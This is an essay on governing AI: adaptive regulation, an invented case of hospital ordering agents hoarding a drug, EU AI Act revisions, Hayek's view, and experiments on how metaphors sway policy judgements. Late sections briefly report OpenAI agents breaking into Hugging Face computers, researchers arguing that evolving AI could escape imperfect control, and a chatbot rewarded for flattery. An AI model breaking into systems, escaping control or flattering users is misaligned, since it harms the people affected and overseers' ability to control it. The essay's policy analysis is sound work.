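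*Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, a 2024 paper by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues from the think tank New America, describes liability as a feedback loop. Harm leads to lawsuits, which give companies a reason to prevent further harm, and courts can adjust the boundaries as the technology changes. It recommends adding binding liability to disclosure rules and voluntary standards, and opposes any blanket exemption for AI.

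LaForge and colleagues want an international "fit, adaptive response system" that could expand quickly after a surprise. It might include a global observatory, a neutral scientific body that would keep a database of incidents and identify the measurements that show when a risk has become unacceptable. They also warn that policymakers who panic about a new ability may write a rule that makes things worse in the long run.

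### One shortage under two rules

An invented case shows how the tools of adaptive regulation work. Each of 100 hospitals normally orders 100 boxes of a drug every week. A company sells an AI agent that places these orders and buys extra when other hospitals buy more than usual. If n hospitals use the agent, then for every extra box that hospitals order in one week, the agents order n/50 extra boxes in total the next week. Then a delivery arrives late, and one hospital orders 100 extra boxes.

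| Hospitals using the agent | Extra boxes next week for each extra box this week | What follows from the first 100 extra boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | About 111 extra boxes in total |
| 40 | 0.8 | 500 extra boxes in total |
| 100 | 2 | Extra orders double every week, reaching 12,800 in the seventh week after the late delivery |

Under a fixed rule, officials test the agent once, by itself. It orders sensibly, so they issue a certificate and all 100 hospitals start using it. Seven weeks after the late delivery, the extra orders exceed the normal demand of 10,000 boxes a week, and the drug runs out. The agent still meets every condition of its certificate, so the officials have to change the rule before they can act.

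Under an adaptive rule, officials run the same test but release the agent in stages, to 5 hospitals, then 40, then 100. Little happens at 5. At 40, the late delivery leads to 500 extra orders, and a few hospitals run short. From the incident reports that hospitals must file, officials learn that every hospital ordering extra uses the same agent. They postpone the last stage, limit each hospital's orders to 10% above normal, and schedule a review in a year to check whether the limit is still needed.

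Other tools would have helped even with all 100 hospitals using the agent. A circuit breaker that suspended automatic ordering at 1,000 extra boxes a week would have tripped in the fourth week, and staff would have ordered by hand. If the hospitals had been partitioned into five groups of 20, with agents able to see only the orders in their own group, each extra box would have led to only 0.4 more the next week and the extra ordering would have died out.

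Using several suppliers protects against a different kind of failure, in which every hospital loses its agents at once. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance every year of releasing an update that disables its agents. With one supplier, all 100 hospitals would lose their agents together about once a century. With five independent suppliers serving 20 hospitals each, some hospitals would lose theirs about once every 20 years, but all 100 would almost never lose them in the same year. The average number of hospitals affected each year is the same, but hospitals can more easily help one another when only some of them have lost their agents. This benefit disappears if all five suppliers build on the same flawed model.

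The adaptive rule also depended on luck. If no delivery had been late during the second stage, the officials would have learned nothing and approved the third. A fixed rule with a limit on orders would have prevented the shortage, but somebody would have had to foresee hoarding to include the limit. Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it, to look for such reactions, but a simulation would have revealed this problem only if its designers had included agents that watched one another's orders.

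Scheduled reviews also depend on officials carrying them out, and most attempts at adaptive management never got as far as the planned experiment.

### What existing law can revise

The EU's AI Act already has some adaptive features. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or member governments object within a set period.

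A threshold like this needs revision because it can come to cover too many ordinary models or miss capable ones. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose model used a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it within two years, so the rule would gradually cover more ordinary models. Better methods have the opposite effect. If they halved the necessary computation every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth of that three years later, and a model with that ability could fall below the threshold.

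Kolt and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk uses. The Act names factors to consider, such as how widely people use a system and what harm it has already done, but sets no thresholds for them. They see advantages in leaving this open, because nobody can write a detailed rule for every possibility. They are more critical of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and in their view largely ignores cascades. This criticism is a little unfair, since the definition also requires that the risk can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model.

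The largest change to the Act so far was made by an amending law, not through the Commission's power to revise it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because technical standards were not ready, not because anyone had found the systems to be safer than expected. The delay shows that the EU can change its rules, but it is not an example of the learning from results that Kolt and colleagues have in mind.

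Some rules are even easier to change. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary AI framework a "living document". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left many decisions to government agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The cost of changing the rules

A company that spent money to meet the August 2026 deadline was worse off than a rival that waited. If companies expect another delay, fewer will prepare, which will make the delay harder to refuse. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule. A large company can send lawyers to every review, while a small company or a group of victims may not be able to.

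Officials can reduce both problems by setting the procedure in advance and leaving only the content open. In the hospital case, they could announce that the limit on orders will end after a year without a shortage, and that any stricter limit will start only after three months' notice. Lobbyists would then have less to argue about, although they might dispute what counts as a shortage.

This solution conflicts with Kolt and colleagues' preference for open-ended standards, since a trigger written in advance doesn't help with events nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed triggers for what officials already know how to measure and a separate, time-limited emergency power for everything else. Fixed rules also offer less certainty than they seem to, because a legislature can change them, as companies in the EU found out six days before a deadline.

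### The same premise, the opposite policy

The economist Friedrich Hayek used a similar idea about complexity to argue against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it all in time. But when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he advised policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape the product themselves. On this view, officials who cannot forecast AI cannot forecast the effects of their AI rules either, so they should interfere less.

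In *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* (*Review of Austrian Economics*, 2025), Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison recommend "soft law", such as non-binding standards, together with private governance and a federal structure. They also warn that unplanned order can be harmful, and that generative AI can strengthen "perverse" forms of it, such as conspiracy networks and violent militias, by making persuasive content cheaper to produce.

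Hayek's argument depends on prices, and a price includes only the costs that the seller or user has to pay. If an agent defrauds a stranger, its price will not rise unless a court makes one of them pay for the damage. Trial and error also requires errors that people can survive and correct. Both conditions are easy to meet for an agent that books holidays, because an unhappy customer can complain and switch to another, but neither is met if an agent helps someone make a dangerous virus.

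An official therefore cannot choose between following Hayek and following Kolt and colleagues just by knowing that AI is unpredictable. She also has to know how quickly the harm would spread, whether anyone could undo it and whether the people causing it would pay for it. The answers vary so much between uses of AI that one policy for all of them is unlikely to be right.

### What "complexity" adds

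Officials already use most of these tools on things that few people would call complex adaptive systems. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and regulators collect reports of side effects after it goes on sale. Sanyal's own example is ordinary software. Business Today reports that he cited the 2024 outages, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped airports and cash machines from working. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It doesn't take a theory of complexity to see that a staged release would have limited the damage.

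Rapid change is also a sufficient reason to revise rules. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) bases its case partly on the speed at which AI is improving, and that part of the argument would hold even if AI systems never interacted. LaForge and colleagues themselves ask whether complexity thinking can lead to specific tools. Several of their proposals, such as public research centres and international hotlines, can also be justified on other grounds.

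The comparison is more useful for deciding what to test and count. A drug regulator can learn a lot by studying patients separately, because one patient's reaction to a pill seldom depends on what other patients take. In the hospital case, even a thorough test of a single agent would not have revealed the hoarding. An official who thought of the hospitals as a complex adaptive system would have tested 40 agents together and asked the company how many hospitals planned to use the same agent.

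## Whether the choice of comparison changes judgement, and what it hides

A comparison that helps an official decide what to test may also influence her conclusions, perhaps without her noticing. Some of the best-known experiments on this effect are about crime, not AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, with the same crime figures in both versions. The researchers then sorted people's proposed solutions into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and social reform, such as reducing poverty or improving schools.

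The first experiment used 485 students, and the other four each used about 170 to 250 people recruited online. Participants proposed their own solutions in the first three experiments and chose which of four issues to investigate in the last two.

| Where people met the metaphor | Beast: share choosing enforcement | Virus: share choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Several vivid phrases in the report | 74% | 56% |
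| One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a word exercise before the report | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of issue | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then a choice of issue | 31% | 36% |

The metaphor made a difference only when it came early enough to affect how people read the rest of the crime report. Only 3% to 15% of people, depending on the experiment, thought it had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that in two of the experiments the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8 or 9.

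But they never compared either metaphor with a plain description in the same experiment, so it was hard to tell whether "beast" had pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it.

### A failed replication and a smaller effect

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to choose from a list of policies and again found that the metaphor affected their choices, even among those who could not remember it. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated that study and added a version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases that might suggest a beast or a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened".

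Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and the metaphor made no detectable difference. In the largest, 1,026 participants ranked five policies. On average, 1.10 of each person's top two choices favoured enforcement when crime was called a "problem", 1.05 when it was called a "beast" and 1.09 when it was called a "virus". Two of the experiments also recorded people's views beforehand, and reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read.

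Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on counting one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as enforcement, as both teams had done. In 2011 people had rated these programmes 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new group rated them 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified them as reform, and combined data from part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. With this change, 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus".

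This weakly supports the original finding. Under the old count, the same data appeared to show the opposite effect. The difference was barely statistically significant in a model that adjusted for age, sex and politics. But a plain comparison of the two percentages is not significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a simpler experiment with only two policies, street patrols and education. Among participants who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". This effect is less than half the size of those they reported in 2011. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in the same experiment, so the researchers' own later data do not support the idea that a metaphor can matter more than party.

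Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, generally find that metaphors persuade people slightly more than literal wording does, though results vary widely between studies. Brugman, Burgers and Vis, in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, point out that most overviews had covered only experiments that changed individual words. The metaphors tested in experiments may also be unusually mild. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who interpret political language typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than scholars who measure people's responses do.

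A book-length argument that AI is evolving might therefore change more minds than one word in a crime report. But such a book also contains reasons, and a reader who finds them convincing is persuaded by more than the metaphor.

### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped most of them into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over that period, people increasingly described AI as human-like (up 34% on the researchers' measure) and warm (up 41%).

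In Cheng and colleagues' study, the metaphors people used for AI, together with how warm, competent and human-like those metaphors made it seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. This does not show that the metaphor caused the distrust, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. The study did not measure support for regulation.

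It may be mainly specialists who compare AI to evolution or an ecosystem. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares lists of metaphors from 2024 and 2025, which its author compiled with help from the AI model Claude. The lists include a parrot and an octopus, but not an evolutionary process or an ecosystem.

Researchers who study AI metaphors sometimes claim more for the crime experiments than the results support. Cheng and colleagues write that the virus metaphor made people prefer rehabilitation to punishment, but in the first experiment most people who read "virus" still favoured enforcement. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), which sorts political metaphors into 49 types for use in debates about AI, cites the 2013 experiments among the evidence that metaphors are "highly persuasive".

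Neither the crime experiments nor Cheng and colleagues' survey tested whether people become more or less willing to regulate AI when someone describes it as evolving, as an ecosystem or as an organism. A direct test would give different groups the same facts about AI with different comparisons, and it would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p and q, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about this many people:

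n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Detecting the difference between 74% and 56% in the first crime experiment takes about 106 people per group. The smaller difference in the 2015 reply, between 34.0% and 29.6%, requires about 1,750 per group, four times as many as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had. An experiment comparing all three biological descriptions with a plain one would have four groups, so it would need about 7,000 people to detect an effect that small.

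### One comparison with opposite lessons

The crime metaphors had an advantage over some AI metaphors because people agreed on what to do about a real beast or a real virus. Before their first experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people to imagine each one attacking a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it, and everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. People agree much less about what an ecosystem implies.

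Hendrycks expects competition among AI systems to make them dangerous, while the science writer Matt Ridley expects it to make them safe. According to Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he told a conference in London that people should call AI "them" instead of "it". He expects many species of AI to keep each other in check, just as neither viruses nor great white sharks have taken over the world.

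Ridley's argument is a reasonable reply to someone who imagines a single AI with no rivals. But a balance among predators does not protect their prey. Although no fish has taken over the coral reef, any given small fish is still likely to be eaten. AI systems would also have to differ enough to restrain one another, but many products may run on copies of the same model. An official who accepts that AI is like an ecosystem therefore still has to decide whether to encourage or restrain competition.

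### From a journal article to a headline

A comparison can also reach the public without its original conditions. In their PNAS article of April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote about AI systems that could evolve. In a passage that Quillette quotes, they said that such systems "might pose risks" long before reaching human-level intelligence.

TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* dropped the "might". According to the rest of its headline, AI "adapts to survive in ways we cannot predict", and autonomous systems will inevitably follow the path of Darwinian evolution. The headline puts the words about an invasive species in quotation marks, but they do not appear in the article, which quotes all three scientists.

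The article begins more carefully, describing systems that "could emerge very soon" and that differ from today's AI. After citing antibiotic and pesticide resistance, it says the same thing "will happen with AI". Near the end it calls the study "a warning, not a prediction", but immediately adds that evolutionary biology "has never been wrong" about natural selection.

The meaning of "inevitable" changed too. Steels had said it was inevitable that AI development would eventually use the power of evolution, which is a forecast about what developers will do. In the headline, the systems follow the path by themselves, with no mention of developers.

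The scientists are partly responsible. Müller said that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control", and he and his colleagues had argued that any imperfect control would favour systems that escape. But the article's arguments are about speed, deception and control, and nothing in it supports the claim that people cannot predict how AI will adapt. Even its main example, antibiotic resistance, was predictable in an important respect. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, could not have named the mutations, but he warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant.

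TechRadar also gets some of the biology wrong. It claims that evolution has defeated every attempt to control bacteria and pests, yet the bacterium that causes strep throat is still vulnerable to penicillin after more than 80 years. It also claims that AI systems could share a way of escaping control, while natural organisms must each evolve their own solutions. But bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, which is one reason resistance spreads so quickly.

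In Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026), the biologist PZ Myers complains more broadly that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Such complaints matter most when an argument depends on the mistake. TechRadar's error about bacteria makes shared learning look like a danger unique to AI, when doctors have decades of experience with something similar. But not all biologists oppose the comparison, since Müller and Szathmáry are biologists themselves.

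### Whether biological language excuses companies

A more serious criticism is that biological language makes companies' decisions look like natural events, as the headline does by leaving out the developers. *Darwin in the machine* (2025) examines how AI researchers use evolutionary language and raises the question of their responsibility for its effect on the public's view of AI. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot "evolved" a habit of flattery may not ask who decided to reward flattering answers.

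Thibodeau and Boroditsky recount a case in which a metaphor may have led police to overlook a duty. A serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police, hoping to trap him, withheld information that could have prevented some of the attacks. George Kelling, who studied policing, thought that the officers saw themselves as hunters and so neglected their duty to warn people. They might have withheld the information anyway, but thinking about the hunt could plausibly have made warnings seem less important.

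Evolutionary writers have a good reply to the criticism, because many of them name people's choices as the cause. Hendrycks blames competition and wants institutions that restrain it. A fisheries scientist can say that competition between boats leads to overfishing without excusing the captains. If officials stop one captain, the others will catch his share, so the limit has to apply to everyone. Someone who discusses only individual companies' decisions may miss this.

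A zoo is legally responsible for harm its tiger causes, even when the tiger is behaving naturally. Who seems responsible for AI depends largely on which biological comparison a writer chooses. Calling a company a breeder implies that it is responsible for what it breeds, but a writer who describes the market as an ecosystem may suggest that nobody is responsible.

The criticism is strongest when a company itself uses the comparison. A chief executive who says competition forced her decision still made that decision. Large companies also lobby over the rules of competition, so they help create the pressure they complain about.

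Non-biological comparisons can also hide responsibility. Making Science Public observes that words such as "assistant" and "toolbox" focus on the individual user, which makes it the user's job to use AI wisely. It also reports that "tool" is now regarded as "perhaps the most insidious metaphor", because it makes a product seem neutral when its makers have built their values into it.

### Two descriptions without biology

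Two influential essays from 2025 offer alternatives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays to slow the effects of AI, even if the models improve quickly.

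*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a *Science* paper by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these helps people use information that others have gathered, as prices do in Hayek's account of markets. The paper treats a language model as a new way to summarise and reorganise what people have written, not as an intelligent agent with aims of its own.

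| Description | What an official would expect | What she would examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving population | Traits that spread because they help models get copied | Which models people copy, and why |
| Normal technology | Gradual effects that differ between industries | How organisations use AI, and what goes wrong |
| Cultural and social technology | Changes in who controls information and who profits from it | Ownership, payment of writers and artists, and loss of cultural variety |

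These descriptions can all be partly right. A market is a complex adaptive system, so Farrell and his colleagues' view is compatible with the network comparison. Their view also raises questions that biological comparisons tend to leave out, such as whether a company should pay the people whose writing it used.

Both essays are less helpful on AI agents, because neither an electric motor nor a library could break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the break-in as a security failure with familiar remedies, such as tighter limits on what agents can reach, and they may be right about the remedies. But an official who expected AI's effects to arrive slowly might not have put those limits in place.

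Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know how AI will develop. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by collecting better evidence, and to build resilience, the ability to cope with harm, including unforeseen harm. Their proposals, which include incident reporting and whistleblower protection, overlap with the adaptive regulation that Kolt and colleagues derive from complexity theory, so officials can reach much of the same policy without comparing AI to anything alive. The idea of resilience owes a good deal to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who wrote about it in 1973 and later worked on adaptive management with Walters, but people can build resilience without thinking in ecological terms, as when a hospital installs a backup generator.

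The policies differ more over open models. Müller and colleagues demand complete central control of copying, which would prevent developers from publishing powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting open models, partly because doing so would make many products depend on a few models, and a single flaw could then affect all of those products.
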